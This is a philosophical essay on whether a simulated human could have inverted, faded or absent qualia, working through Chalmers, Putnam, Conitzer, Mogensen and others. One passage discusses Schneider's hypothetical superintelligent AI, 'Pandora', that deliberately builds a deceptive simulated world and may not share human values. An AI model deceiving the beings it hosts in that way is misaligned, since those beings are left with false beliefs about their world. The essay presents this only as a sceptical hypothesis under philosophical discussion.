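In the hot pan case, Mara-S had a false belief about her own pain. A false belief is much harder to find when only her colours are inverted. Suppose tomatoes look to her, and to everyone else in her simulated world, the way grass looks to Mara. Mara-S looks at a tomato and says, "I'm having a red experience." Mara says the same about her own tomato and is right. Whether Mara-S is right too depends on what she means by "red experience".

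### Four ways to think about a colour experience

Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, separated four concepts a person can use to think about the look of a tomato. Two of them pick out the look by what causes it. "Red experience" can mean the quality that red things typically cause in normal people in my community, or the quality they typically cause in me. These are the same quality for most people, but not for someone with inverted colours who lives among ordinary people. If she looks at a tomato and says she is having a red experience, she is right in the individual sense but unknowingly wrong in the community sense.

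A person can also attend to the look and think of it as "this quality". Like any use of "this", the phrase refers to whatever she is attending to, without specifying what it is like.

The remaining concept, which Chalmers calls a pure phenomenal concept, captures the quality itself. He explains it using the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen any colours. Before Mary sees her first tomato, she can already think that tomatoes cause red experiences, in the community sense. When she sees it, she learns what those experiences are like and so gains the pure phenomenal concept. Chalmers compares this to the concept of a shape. If Jill shows Jack her favourite shape, a circle, Jack can think "her favourite shape is this one", but he could think that about any shape she showed him. He can also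 think that her favourite shape is a circle, which is more informative.

Chalmers then imagines Inverted Mary, who is physically and functionally just like Mary but sees colours inverted, as does everyone around her. Like Mary, she learns something when she first sees a tomato, but she learns that tomatoes cause the colour experience Mary has when looking at grass. Mara-S is in much the same position. The example requires only that we can conceive of such a twin without contradiction, so it is compatible with Chalmers's view that functional isomorphs do in fact have the same experiences.

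The table shows which of Mara-S's beliefs are true as she looks at the tomato. It adds a belief about the world that contains her computer, assuming that people there see tomatoes as Mara does.

| What Mara-S believes | If her colours are inverted |
|---|---|
| "I am having the experience that red things typically cause in my community." | True, because her neighbours' colours are inverted too |
| "I am having the experience that red things typically cause in me." | True |
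| "I am having an experience of this quality." | True, but almost empty |
| "This quality is *such-and-such*", where she grasps the quality itself | True, but Mara's matching belief concerns a different quality |
| "My experience is like that of people in the world that runs ours." | False |

The inversion leaves Mara-S's everyday beliefs about colour experience true. The only false belief is the one about people outside the simulation, which she may never have considered. Chalmers notes that a person with inverted colours means what she thinks she means by "red", in the individual sense, unless the inversion was recent. Mara-S's everyday beliefs could therefore be false if engineers had copied her from Mara yesterday.

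The table also shows why step 4, that the two women judge their experience exactly alike, may be false. If Chalmers is right about pure concepts, Mara's belief rules out that her tomato looks to her the way grass does, while Mara-S's rules out that her tomato looks to her the way Mara's looks to Mara. But neither belief implies that the other woman sees tomatoes differently.

### A belief that cannot be false

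Chalmers goes further and argues that some of these beliefs cannot be false. He calls them direct phenomenal beliefs. A person has one when they attend to a quality, form a concept from it and apply the concept to that same quality. He pictures the concept as having a slot that the quality itself fills. If the look of the tomato changed, the contents of the slot would change too, and the belief would still be true. He admits that the truth of these beliefs follows more or less from the definition. The substantive claim is that people have such beliefs, and he thinks Mary forms one when she sees her first tomato.

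The guarantee covers very little of what people say about their experience. Someone who expects a burn may briefly mistake a cold touch for a hot one, because she is applying her old concept of heat to a new sensation. Chalmers thinks that "I am in pain" and "I am having a red experience" usually apply old concepts too, so they can also be false. A person can grasp each of two shades correctly and still wrongly believe that they match. She can also wrongly believe that she is not having some experience, and she may have no beliefs about experiences she isn't attending to.

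The same limits apply to faded qualia. "Vivid" is an old concept, so Mara-S could be wrong that the tomato looks vivid even if she had also formed a direct belief about its dull look. If her qualia are absent, she has no experience to give a direct concept its content. Chalmers thinks the concept would then have no content, and her belief would be either false or empty.

A person can also be wrong about whether she has a direct belief. In Chalmers's example, Nancy looks at a coloured square and tries to pick out its exact shade, without noticing that the left half is a different red from the right. There is no single shade to pick out, so she has formed no direct belief, though she may be sure that she has. One might object that the guarantee is useless to someone who can't tell when it applies. A true mathematical belief could not have been false either, but that doesn't help a student who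 can't tell which of her beliefs are true. Chalmers suggests, without claiming to have settled the matter, that failures like Nancy's occur only when a person picks out no quality at all, so the successful cases could still form a recognisable class.

Chalmers argues that Mary's belief is not trivial, even though it cannot be false, because it rules out every possibility in which she is experiencing some other quality. "I am here" cannot be false either, but it rules out almost nothing. This seems right, but Mary cannot tell anyone else what she has ruled out. Chalmers accepts that no public word expresses a direct concept and that a word coined for one would be private in Wittgenstein's sense, but he denies that this would make the word meaningless. He thinks that having a concept requires a fact about what it applies to now, but not the ability to recognise the same thing again later. If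 he is right, Mara-S can have a definite and true belief about how her tomato looks, but the belief gives her no way to compare that look with how Mara's tomato looks to Mara.

### What "biological" means in a simulated world

Mara-S can be wrong about people outside the simulation only if she can think about them. Putnam's work on reference, one of the main sources of content externalism, suggests this may be difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* defines content externalism roughly as the thesis that a person's physical or social surroundings partly determine the contents of her thoughts. In Putnam's best-known example, Oscar lives on Earth, and his double, Toscar, lives on a planet where a different liquid, XYZ, fills the lakes. Neither man knows any chemistry, and nothing inside their heads explains any difference in what they mean. Yet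 Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and Toscar's refers to XYZ, because those are the liquids that each man and his neighbours call "water".

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam used a similar idea to argue that we cannot be brains in vats. Suppose a brain has spent its whole existence in a vat, and a computer supplies all its experiences. It has never encountered a vat or met anyone who has. Some feature of the computer's program causes it to use the word "vat", so the word refers to that feature, if it refers to anything. When the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is not about the vat that contains it, and is false in the brain's own language. The thought is also false for an ordinary person with a body, so nobody who thinks they have always been a brain in a vat can be right.

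According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, it is far from clear what this argument proves, because a brain in a vat could go through the same reasoning and reach the same conclusion. Whether the argument works also depends on how long the brain has been in the vat. Briesen (2008), in *Skepticism, Externalism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, considered it ineffective against recent envatment, in which someone puts an ordinary person's brain in a vat after she has learned to speak. Her word "vat" would still refer to vats, so her suspicion that she is a brain in a vat could be true.

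Mara-S learned the word "biological" at school, from lessons about simulated cells. By Putnam's reasoning, her word refers to things made of such cells, including her. So she is right when she says "I am biological". She is also right that her experience is ordinary biological experience, since tomatoes look to her as they look to everyone else she calls biological. When dfranke's critic suggests that her qualia differ from those a creature of flesh ought to have, he uses "creature of flesh" to mean creatures like Mara. If Mara-S repeats his suggestion, it is false, because she uses the phrase to mean creatures like herself.

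The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, which it traces to Putnam, on which "cat" would still refer to cats if they turned out to be automata. On that view, Mara-S could find out that her cells are patterns in a computer's memory and still truly call herself biological. But if engineers had copied her from Mara yesterday, "I am biological" would be false because, like the recently envatted person, she would still be using words that Mara learned from real cells.

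### Describing the world outside

Mara-S doesn't need the word "biological". People can describe things that have never affected them. The phrase "the tallest mountain on the nearest inhabited planet" refers to a particular mountain, if there are other inhabited planets, though nobody here has seen it. Mara-S can do the same if the meanings of her words don't depend too heavily on her surroundings. "Computer" looks suitable, because a computer is anything organised to compute, whatever it is made of. Her word therefore covers the machine that runs her, even though she learned it from simulated laptops.

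To compare her experience with that of people outside, Mara-S also needs the words "experience" and "like". Chalmers holds that conscious twins share the same general concept of experience even when their colour experiences differ. He also suggests that words for likeness and difference between experiences may be an exception to the rule that pure phenomenal concepts have no public expression. So Mara-S can probably think "my experience is like that of people in the world that runs ours", and that thought can be false.

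If her colours are inverted, she can even imagine how her tomato would look to Mara, because grass looks that way to her. She can consider this hypothesis but has no reason to prefer it to others. If her qualia are alien, she can think that tomatoes look different to people outside the simulation, but she cannot imagine how.

### Why simulated tomatoes might be real

All this assumes that there are red things in Mara-S's world for her beliefs to be about. If the tomato is an illusion, "the experience that red things typically cause in me" may not refer to anything. In his essay *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers disputes the impression that a brain in a vat is deluded when it believes that it is walking in the sunlight but is actually in a dark lab.

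In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a reply to critics of his book *Reality+*, Chalmers takes as one of his main premises that physical theories are structural. Physics describes how photons behave and interact with other things, but not what they are like in themselves. So photons are whatever behaves and interacts in that way. In Mara-S's world, patterns of bits do, so her world contains photons made of bits. If the same is true of the other things physics describes, there is a real tomato in front of her, and it is made of bits too.

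The functionalist definition of the quale of red treats qualia in the same way. Concepts that pick out a look by what causes it do work somewhat like this, so Mara-S's beliefs about the experiences that red things cause are true, but pure concepts do not. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers explains that we observe only the structure and function of external objects, and that consciousness is the only case in which "we can have access to something other than structure and function". A functionalist would deny that consciousness is an exception, but then Mara-S could not have inverted qualia at all.

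The philosopher Christopher Peacocke doubts that we can pick out even space by its role alone. In an example Chalmers quotes, sounds in a two-dimensional world affect one another only when they are close in pitch. Pitch therefore plays part of the role Chalmers gives to space, but it doesn't seem to be a dimension of space. Chalmers replies that if pitch had also caused our experiences of a third dimension all along, we would conclude that the third dimension was partly made of pitch.

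This reply uses experience to identify space, which causes no difficulty if only Mara-S's colour experiences differ from Mara's. But if Mara-S's experience of space were alien, nothing in her world would cause the spatial experiences that Mara has, so it would be less clear that the tomato had a shape and location in Mara's sense. Chalmers is interested in an account of space that leaves out experience, which would avoid this difficulty, but his reply to Peacocke does not depend on one.

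### Critics of simulation realism

Terry Horgan, another of the book's critics, rejects Chalmers's realism about simulated objects. As Chalmers reports Horgan's view, experience acquaints us with spatial properties themselves, and we attribute those properties to the things around us. A brain in a vat also attributes them to the things around it, but those things don't have them, so most of its beliefs about them are false. On this view, Mara-S would be mistaken in thinking that the tomato is within reach.

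Chalmers accepts part of this. He says experience presents apples as having a primitive quality of Redness, as if in the Garden of Eden, and as located in an absolute space that contains everything. Things in a simulation have neither that Redness nor that kind of location. But science has taught us that our own apples aren't Red in that sense either, and relativity suggests that our space isn't absolute. Apples are still red in the ordinary sense, and the basketball player Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. This is a good reply, because if the lack of Edenic space made Mara-S's beliefs about her tomato false, Mara's would probably be false too. Even if Horgan is right, Mara-S is mistaken about where the tomato is, not about how it looks to her. The brain in a vat in Horgan's objection has the same experiences as an ordinary person, so the objection doesn't bear on whether silicon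 changes experience.

Hanley (2016) used the meaning of kind terms to argue that Chalmers's view, even if otherwise attractive, does not defeat scepticism. If Chalmers is right that conscious twins share the general concept of experience, this kind of objection applies more to words like "tomato" and "cell" than to "experience".

Schneider, in *Illusory world skepticism*, grants that simulated worlds are real but argues that a real world can still be a deliberate deception. In her example, a superintelligent AI called Pandora builds a simulation as unlike its own world as possible, with invented laws and a fake history. She contrasts this with simulations that aim for accuracy, such as climate models. She thinks that if we are in a simulation, its designer is probably a superintelligent AI, which we could not count on to share human values. She therefore takes deception seriously, though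 she allows that its likelihood may be below ten per cent.

If Mara-S lives in such a world, her tomato may be real while everything she believes about ancient Rome is false. Some of her beliefs about experience could be false too. Pandora could give her neighbours different colour experiences from hers, so that she was wrong about which experience red things typically cause in her community. Or it could use a scripture to convince her, falsely, that people outside see exactly as she does. But her direct belief about how the tomato looks would still be true, if Chalmers is right that such beliefs cannot be false. If Pandora's own world contains nothing like a tomato, there may be no fact about whether hers looks right by that world's standards.

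### Fonda and the monitor

In *A Puzzle about Further Facts*, Conitzer (2018) imagines Fonda, who wanders into a computer lab where a monitor shows a virtual universe from the point of view of an agent called Alpha. By watching, she learns the physics of Alpha's universe. She also realises that the program must include code for the display, and that changing only this code could make everything red on the screen appear blue without changing the simulated physics. Conitzer calls the colours on the screen a "further fact", because the physics of Alpha's universe doesn't determine them.

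In the next version, Fonda wears a virtual reality headset and becomes so absorbed that she forgets the outside world and who she is. She thinks that, under the same physical laws, the sky could have looked to her the way the ground does. She is right, because someone in the lab could make this happen by editing the display code. In the last version, she goes for a walk in the ordinary world and has the same thought about our sky.

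Conitzer thinks Fonda's reasoning is clearly sound at the monitor, where she knows about the display code. He finds it hard to see why it would be sound in the headset but not on the walk, since he can adjust the story to remove any relevant difference in her evidence. So if we cannot soundly reach her conclusion about our own world, the most plausible view is that she cannot soundly reach it in the headset either. Having forgotten the lab, she cannot rule out that the laws around her determine how the sky looks. She could rule this out if she remembered that she was in a simulation, even if she remembered nothing else.

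The example shows that someone can be right that her colours could have been inverted without being justified in believing it. She also doesn't need words for the outside world, since she is comparing how her own sky and ground look. Conitzer also concludes that if our evidence is like Fonda's in the headset, we cannot be certain that the physics of our world determines our qualia, though we may still have no good reason to think that it doesn't.

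Conitzer limits the example to Fonda's experience and leaves open whether Alpha has any. He allows that someone could argue that the simulated physics fully determines Alpha's experience. Mara-S is in Alpha's position, so changing the colours on the monitor would change what Fonda sees but would not affect Mara-S. Conitzer also warns against treating a colour on a screen like a felt quality. Fonda can be wrong about what the screen displays, while many philosophers think a person is less likely to be wrong about her own experience.

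Fonda in the headset is closer to the beings Chalmers (1990) describes in *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True*. These beings move around in a simulated environment, but their minds are separate programs that do not follow its physics. If they looked inside their heads, they would find an empty box, whereas Mara-S would find a simulated brain that does all her thinking.

Inverting the display also changes what happens in Fonda's brain, because different light reaches her eyes. If someone edited the code while she was watching, she would see the sky change colour. So Fonda after the switch is not a functional isomorph of Fonda before it, whereas Mara-S is a functional isomorph of Mara.

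## Whether experience could change without anyone noticing

Editing the display would change the light that reached Fonda's eyes. Suppose instead that the light stayed the same and someone changed only what her brain was made of, with each part still doing the same job. If substrate dependence is true, her experience might change without her noticing. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that such unnoticed changes are so implausible that we should accept organisational invariance instead, which implies that a silicon isomorph of a person has exactly that person's experiences.

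Chalmers argues that a silicon isomorph with different experiences is naturally impossible, meaning that the actual laws of nature rule it out, though he doesn't claim to have a proof. Being able to imagine such an isomorph doesn't refute him, just as being able to imagine a universe without relativity doesn't refute Einstein. Critics of functionalism had found it absurd that the population of China, suitably organised, might have a mind. Chalmers replied that it seems just as absurd that a hundred billion neurons should have one, and yet they do. Since there were intuitions on both sides, he tried to show what else a believer in substrate dependence would have to accept.

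### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Suppose that a silicon isomorph of Chalmers, which he calls Robot, would have no experience at all. Surgeons could turn Chalmers's brain into a copy of Robot's in small stages. They first replace a single neuron with a chip that computes what the neuron would have done. Tiny converters turn the electrical signals and chemicals that reach the chip into digital form, and others turn its output back into signals and chemicals. When the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can communicate digitally, so the surgeons remove the converters between them. The silicon region grows, with chemistry only at its edges, until no neurons are left. The organisation is the same at every stage, so the patient always says what Chalmers would have said.

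By hypothesis, there is vivid experience at the start and none at the end, so experience must either stop suddenly or fade. If it stops suddenly, a single neuron makes the difference between a whole vivid scene and nothing, and surgeons could turn the scene on and off by swapping that neuron with its chip. Chalmers thinks this would require an abrupt jump in the laws of nature unlike any we know. He points out that even physical systems that change drastically in response to tiny changes pass through intermediate states. If experience behaved the same way, it would fade rather than stop suddenly.

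To describe fading, Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, surrounded by shouting fans and watching players in bright red and yellow. Joe, the patient halfway through the replacements, sees a tepid pink where Chalmers would see bright red, and many shades that would look different to Chalmers look the same to Joe. He experiences the shouting as a distant rumble and the headache as a mild twinge. But Joe is Chalmers's isomorph, so he admires the vivid uniforms and may complain about the noise. If judging something means being in a state with the right causes and effects, he also judges that the uniforms look vivid.

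Joe would therefore be wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, although he reasons as well as Chalmers does. In familiar cases where experience fades or is poorer, functioning differs too. Someone falling asleep doesn't believe she is wide awake, and a dog, whose colour experience is poorer than ours, is also worse at telling colours apart. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, in which case Robot is conscious too.

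Chalmers denies that his argument has the form of the ancient heap puzzle, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand and argues that, since one grain never makes the difference, a single grain is still a heap. He allows that experience might lie on a continuum, but rejects the middle of it because Joe would be so badly mistaken about his own experience there.

### The switch

The argument about Joe doesn't show that Robot's experiences are the same as Chalmers's. Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red, and the patients in between might see shades of purple. None of them would have to be badly mistaken, so Chalmers needs another argument against inverted qualia.

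Chalmers considers the patients with ten per cent of the brain replaced by silicon, twenty per cent and so on, up to the complete isomorph. Over these ten steps, the experience changes from red to blue. Red and blue are too different for all ten steps to be unnoticeable, so at least two neighbouring patients must have experiences different enough that one person who had both would notice. Chalmers imagines himself as one of these two and calls the other Bill. Their brains differ only in one circuit, which makes up at most a tenth of the brain and consists of neurons in Chalmers and silicon in Bill.

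Surgeons put a silicon circuit like Bill's into Chalmers's head as a backup. At first it has no effect on the rest of his brain. A switch can disconnect the neural circuit and connect the silicon one, which is in the corresponding state. Someone flips the switch while Chalmers is looking at a red apple. His brain now works with the same materials as Bill's, so the apple should look blue to him. If the switch is flipped back and forth, his experience of the apple will alternate between red and blue.

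He won't say anything about it, start or even get distracted, because his organisation is exactly what it would have been if nobody had touched the switch. He stares at the apple while its look changes completely, and judges that nothing has happened. Chalmers thought this even harder to believe than Joe's case, because the change is sudden and he is paying full attention. The same switch could make his experience alternate between vivid and dull, so Chalmers also used it against absent qualia. Mogensen reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025) that Chalmers now considers the argument about Joe the stronger of the two.

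The argument doesn't rule out a slight inversion, between dark red and a slightly darker red, because ten unnoticeable steps could cover that distance. Using fewer, larger steps would help, but if surgeons replaced half the brain at once, they might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. Chalmers suggests that colour experience may depend mainly on a small part of the visual cortex, in which case a small circuit could produce the whole inversion. He also admits that qualia might change at the edge of vision, where we aren't attending. But then qualia would depend on organisation when we attend to them and on something else when we don't, which he finds very unattractive.

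Chalmers warns anyone who still believes such switching is possible that the molecules in a neuron change all the time while the neuron keeps doing its job. Natural selection favours keeping that job constant, but not anything else about the neuron. If qualia depend on more than organisation, they may therefore be changing now. We dismiss this idea because we assume we would notice, but anyone who accepts that the switch is possible has given up that assumption.

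The warning is strongest against someone who thinks that qualia depend on the exact arrangement of molecules. Someone who thinks they depend on living neural tissue can reply that a neuron with new molecules is still living neural tissue, while a chip never was. Chalmers says there is no principled reason to treat silicon differently from ordinary changes in neurons, but a biological theory of consciousness would supply one. That reason would have to come from the theory, because introspection would feel just as reliable if qualia were changing unnoticed.

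### What the two arguments imply about Mara-S

Chalmers concedes that Joe's case doesn't rule out inversion, because inverted isomorphs would not be systematically wrong about their experience. When they claim to see a difference, they may really see one, and when they claim that an experience is intense, it may really be intense.

Given this concession, two versions of the wrong-qualia scenario need separate treatment. A Mara-S with faded qualia would, like Joe, be badly mistaken about her experience, which directly conflicts with the principle that rational people are usually right about theirs. A Mara-S with inverted or alien qualia need not be mistaken about how anything looks to her, so the principle gives no direct reason to think she couldn't exist.

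Chalmers's argument against an inverted Mara-S depends on the person with the switch. He has a red experience and then a blue one, so he could be expected to notice the change. Mara-S has only ever had one kind of experience of tomatoes, so even with perfect introspection she would have no change to notice. The argument applies to her only if a series of small replacements connects her to Mara, because then two neighbours in the series would differ noticeably and surgeons could put a switch between them.

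*Digital people*, a blog post about simulated humans, questions whether any such series exists. Replacing a neuron with a chip is different from simulating a whole brain on a computer, and it is hard to see how a living brain could gradually become a simulation. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom the post quotes, thinks that even the replacement is impossible, because neurons do more than pass signals to one another. Small molecules diffuse through them, blood flow affects them, and events inside them regulate their genes. He expects a brain to behave more and more differently as chips are added, but he accepts that engineers might simulate all these processes in a system built from scratch.

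Chalmers anticipated part of this problem. If silicon can't do what neurons do, there is no silicon isomorph for organisational invariance to apply to. He also described a longer series that comes close to a simulation. Tiny people replace the neurons one by one, then gradually take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one person does all the work. A processor that updates records in a computer's memory does much the same job, so the series could lead from Mara to something very like Mara-S. But the series still has to begin by replacing a neuron in a living brain. If Godfrey-Smith is right that such a replacement is impossible but a full simulation is possible, Chalmers's argument might not apply to Mara-S.

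Speed is a further difficulty, because the computer might take a week to simulate a second of Mara-S's life, and a circuit that slow would not work in Mara's head. Chalmers would run the experiment on a version of the system with its speed adjusted, which would leave only the possibility that speed alone inverts qualia. The argument also doesn't rule out that qualia depend on a person's past, because the switch can't vary it. He thinks both ideas are implausible. The second would require a person's past to affect her present experience without leaving any trace in her brain.

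### Searle's prisoner

The philosopher John Searle imagined the replacements differently in a passage of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that Chalmers quotes. As the chips go in, your conscious experience shrinks, and you are amazed to find yourself losing control of your behaviour. A doctor holds up a red object and asks what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your voice calmly say that you see a red object.

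Searle's patient has true beliefs about his experience but can't express them, whereas Joe is mistaken about his. If a patient like Searle's is possible, experience could fade without the patient being mistaken about it.

Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to these beliefs, his amazement or his wish to cry out. The remaining neurons are doing what they did when they supported beliefs about the red object, and Searle would hardly say that the chips support the new ones. Chalmers can just about imagine new materials turning some reds into blues, but he finds it far less credible that they could change a person's thoughts from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" while every process in the brain continued as before.

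This is a strong reply to the story as Searle tells it. The patient hears, draws conclusions, forms wishes and tries to act on them, and some process must carry all of this out. If that process were not physical, he would need a separate mind that could think without his brain. But the reply does not help with Joe, who has no such thoughts.

### Would a rational person notice?

Chalmers assumes that conscious beings can generally judge their own experience accurately unless they are distracted or irrational. Some patients seem to be an exception, because brain damage has left them blind or nearly blind but they insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their ways of forming beliefs are impaired, whereas Joe is as reasonable as anyone at the game.

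According to Mogensen, Block disputes this answer because the processes Joe uses to judge his own experience go completely wrong, which on a natural reading means that they are impaired too. Chalmers says the processes can't be impaired, because Joe is functionally just like him. But this assumes that whether a process works properly depends only on its functional organisation, which is close to what the argument is supposed to show. Mogensen agrees that the premise needs a firmer basis, though he finds Joe's case bizarre and expects someone could repair the argument.

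The evidence for the premise also comes only from people whose brains are made of neurons. We have never compared judgement with experience in someone with the same organisation in a different material, so a believer in substrate dependence can accept that people usually judge their experience correctly and still expect Joe to be different. Chalmers can respond by asking why judgement and experience match so well in us if changing the material could disturb one without the other. The believer has to answer that the laws of nature happen to connect neural activity with the right experiences. That answer isn't absurd, but organisational invariance explains the match with one simple law that covers every material.

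It is an open question whether having an experience always puts a person in a position to know about it. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) lists this among ten features that consciousness might necessarily have, and argues that neither introspection nor any science we will have soon can tell us which of the ten it has. Chalmers needs only the weaker claim that a rational and attentive person would not be wrong about almost everything they experience, but even that is a generalisation from ordinary people to Joe.

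### Two senses of "belief"

How mistaken Joe is also depends on whether a belief about experience is only a functional state or must include the experience itself. He complains, looks for aspirin and regrets coming to the game, so in the functional sense he believes his head is throbbing. But he feels only a mild twinge, so he can't have a belief that includes the experience of throbbing.

A defender of substrate dependence can use this distinction to make Joe less strange. On this view, when surgeons replaced his neurons, they kept the state that makes him complain but lost the experience that used to go with it. The defender never claimed that the two had to go together in silicon. But it is still odd that Joe, who is conscious and still has the twinge, finds himself thinking about a throbbing headache whenever he turns his attention to it.

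Chalmers's later account of phenomenal belief, from 2003, allows Joe, like a faded Mara-S, to have a true direct phenomenal belief about the dull pink while still calling it vivid. But his other thoughts and his speech depend on his organisation, so this belief would never make him retract the word "vivid".

The later account can be reconciled with Chalmers's 1995 reply to Searle if they concern different kinds of belief. The reply said that beliefs must be reflected in the way a system functions, while the later example of Mary and Inverted Mary has two people who function identically but have different beliefs about their colour experiences. Amazement and the wish to cry out need processes that lead to further thoughts and actions, but a direct phenomenal belief can change with the quality it contains even if every process stays the same. The reply therefore rules out Searle's prisoner,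 but not a Joe who has a true belief that he can do nothing with.

### Remembering the other colour

Perhaps the person with the switch would not notice the change because he would not experience it as a change. In *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) distinguished a change of experience from an experience of change. They imagine Bob, who has his own visual cortex and a silicon copy. They call the whole person CarboBob when the original cortex is connected and SiliBob when the copy is. CarboBob sees an apple as red and SiliBob sees it as blue, so flipping the switch changes the experience, but it doesn't follow that either of them experiences the change.

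To experience the change, SiliBob would have to remember how the apple looked to CarboBob. Van Heuveln and his colleagues argue that he can't, because the brain doesn't store colours and retrieve them later. When Bob remembers the look of an apple, his brain reconstructs it with some of the mechanisms in the visual cortex that it used to see the apple. SiliBob's visual cortex is now silicon, so he both sees and remembers the apple as blue, and it doesn't seem to him to have changed.

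They support this with a variation in which a switch instantly replaces Bob's whole brain with a silicon copy and destroys the original. SiliBob's brain and experience would be the same if CarboBob had never existed. If SiliBob had been there all along, he would notice no change, so he notices none now. This makes him very like Mara-S, because he has access only to his own colours and can no more access the person who saw red a moment ago than Mara-S can access Mara.

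This makes the missing reaction much less mysterious, but if SiliBob and CarboBob are the same person, SiliBob is still wrong about how the apple looked to him a second ago. Dennett's coffee tasters could make the same kind of mistake over six years, which seems much easier to believe. Experience may also cover a short stretch of time instead of a single instant, which is one of Schwitzgebel's ten possibilities. If so, a single experience might include both the red before the switch and the blue after it, and it would be harder to blame Bob's failure to notice on memory. Van Heuveln and his colleagues could answer that the silicon cortex also reconstructs the earlier part of the experience, so that the whole experience contains only blue.

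Memory can't explain why a person misses a change if only half of what he sees changes. Hawthorne's *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* describes Fred and Twin Fred, who are physically identical. Someone tells each of them that the right side of his visual experience will change a few times over five minutes without his knowing when. Fred is being lied to, and everything he sees stays red, but the right side of Twin Fred's experience does sometimes turn blue. At one point each man compares the two sides and hesitantly judges that they are the same. Fred is correct, but Twin Fred is wrong, even though he is attending to red on the left and blue on the right at the same time.

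Hawthorne uses the case to challenge the idea that the content of a direct phenomenal concept is just the quality itself. If that were so, then when both sides are red, the judgement that the left matches the right would have the same content as the judgement that the left matches itself. But the second judgement is trivial, while Twin Fred has good reason to hesitate over the first. The comparison takes two acts of attention, so it isn't a direct phenomenal belief in Chalmers's sense, and his guarantee that such beliefs are true doesn't apply to it.

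Hawthorne doesn't claim that Twin Fred is possible under the laws of nature. But if substrate dependence is true, surgeons might create someone like him by installing Chalmers's switch only in the part of the visual cortex that handles the right half of the scene. The patient would look at a large tomato whose left side looked red and whose right side looked blue, and would call it the same colour all over. This also raises a difficulty for Chalmers's concession about inversion. A fully inverted person's experiences keep all their relations of likeness, but a partly inverted patient's might not, if surgeons replaced one half of the visual system before the other. He would be wrong about what he was seeing at that moment, much as Joe is. Anyone who accepts an inverted Mara-S must also accept such patients, or explain why replacing half the visual system would not change half of what the patient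 sees.

### Vague boundaries and whole brains

Mogensen offers such an explanation in replying to the argument about Joe. He wants to defend the view that consciousness requires a biological brain without saying that experience either fades or stops suddenly. He suggests that halfway through the replacements there may be no definite answer to whether the patient is conscious.

Mogensen gives the example of a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace tiny pieces with gold. At some point it is indefinite whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Mogensen thinks the patient could be similar. At first the patient definitely has the vivid experience of the game. Later it is indefinite whether he has it, and in the end he definitely doesn't. He never has some other, duller experience. On this view, Joe is a borderline case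 of someone who sees bright red, rather than someone who sees pink and calls it bright red.

If statements about borderline cases are neither true nor false, as some theories of vagueness hold, then it isn't true of any particular neuron that the patient had the experience before losing that neuron and lacked it afterwards. Other theories hold that there is always a sharp boundary that we can't locate. On those theories experience does stop suddenly, but Mogensen thinks even this is less mysterious than Chalmers suggests. Imagine writing repeatedly that Teru is wearing bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly on the pencil each time. The writing fades until it can't be read, but the last legible sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow. Similarly, whatever carries Joe's experience might get weaker while the uniforms look as bright as ever, until there is no experience left.

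Mogensen supposes that sights, sounds and pains are conscious only as parts of one pattern of brain activity that includes them all. Without this assumption, if surgeons began by replacing all the neurons that handle vision with silicon, we would expect a patient who still heard the crowd but saw nothing, and who would be wildly wrong to say that he could see. With it, he could not lose sight alone, because his overall pattern still includes visual information, though silicon now handles it. Either the whole pattern counts as brain activity and he has the whole experience, or it doesn't and he has none, or there is no definite answer. By the same reasoning, replacing the neurons for half a scene would not change just that half.

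Mogensen acknowledges that both assumptions are controversial. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, think that consciousness can't have borderline cases, and Schwitzgebel considers the question open. Mogensen replies that life developed gradually from single cells to human beings, so a sharp line between conscious and unconscious creatures would be surprising. Chalmers would find it hard to reject the other assumption, because he accepts, with some caveats, that the parts of an experience depend on the whole. Someone who rejects this might prefer a theory like the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's, which holds that activity in small areas at the back of the brain can produce visual experience by itself. But a person may not be able to report that activity, so Lamme's theory also casts doubt on the premise that people generally judge their experience correctly.

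However, the reply does little to help the wrong-qualia argument. Mogensen blocks the argument about Joe by denying that any patient definitely has a duller or different experience. If he is right, silicon never gives anyone faded or inverted qualia on the way from Mara's brain to an isomorph's, and there is no experience at the end of the series. Anyone who holds that Mara-S is conscious but has the wrong qualia needs a different theory of how silicon affects experience.

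### The chip test

Chalmers thinks surgeons could in principle install the switch and ask him what he saw, but he says there would be no point because he already knows he would report a constant red. Yet he also thinks the result would be evidence "hard to seriously dispute". It is difficult to see why, since he would give the same report even if his experience of the apple had turned blue every time. The report therefore doesn't favour either hypothesis.

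Schneider, who imagined Pandora's deceptive simulation, has proposed a test that relies on a similar report. In a 2019 book she worried that replacing a brain with silicon might produce something that behaved like a person but had no experience, since the differences between carbon and silicon matter a great deal for life and may matter for consciousness too. In her chip test, surgeons replace the brain one small part at a time. After each replacement the person introspects, and if part of their experience has gone, they report it and the surgeons stop. If every part is replaced and the person never notices a loss, Schneider concludes that the chips support consciousness. A failed test proves less, because the engineers may have made a bad chip.

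Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, use a simplified brain to explain a problem with the test. Suppose that one part of the brain introspects by sending queries to other regions, including one that normally hosts the feeling of thirst. Surgeons replace that region with a chip that gives the same answers. The introspecting part gets the reply it would have got before, so the person concludes that they still feel thirsty, whether or not the chip produces any feeling. Real introspection is surely more complicated, but a chip that performs the old region's function would create the same difficulty.

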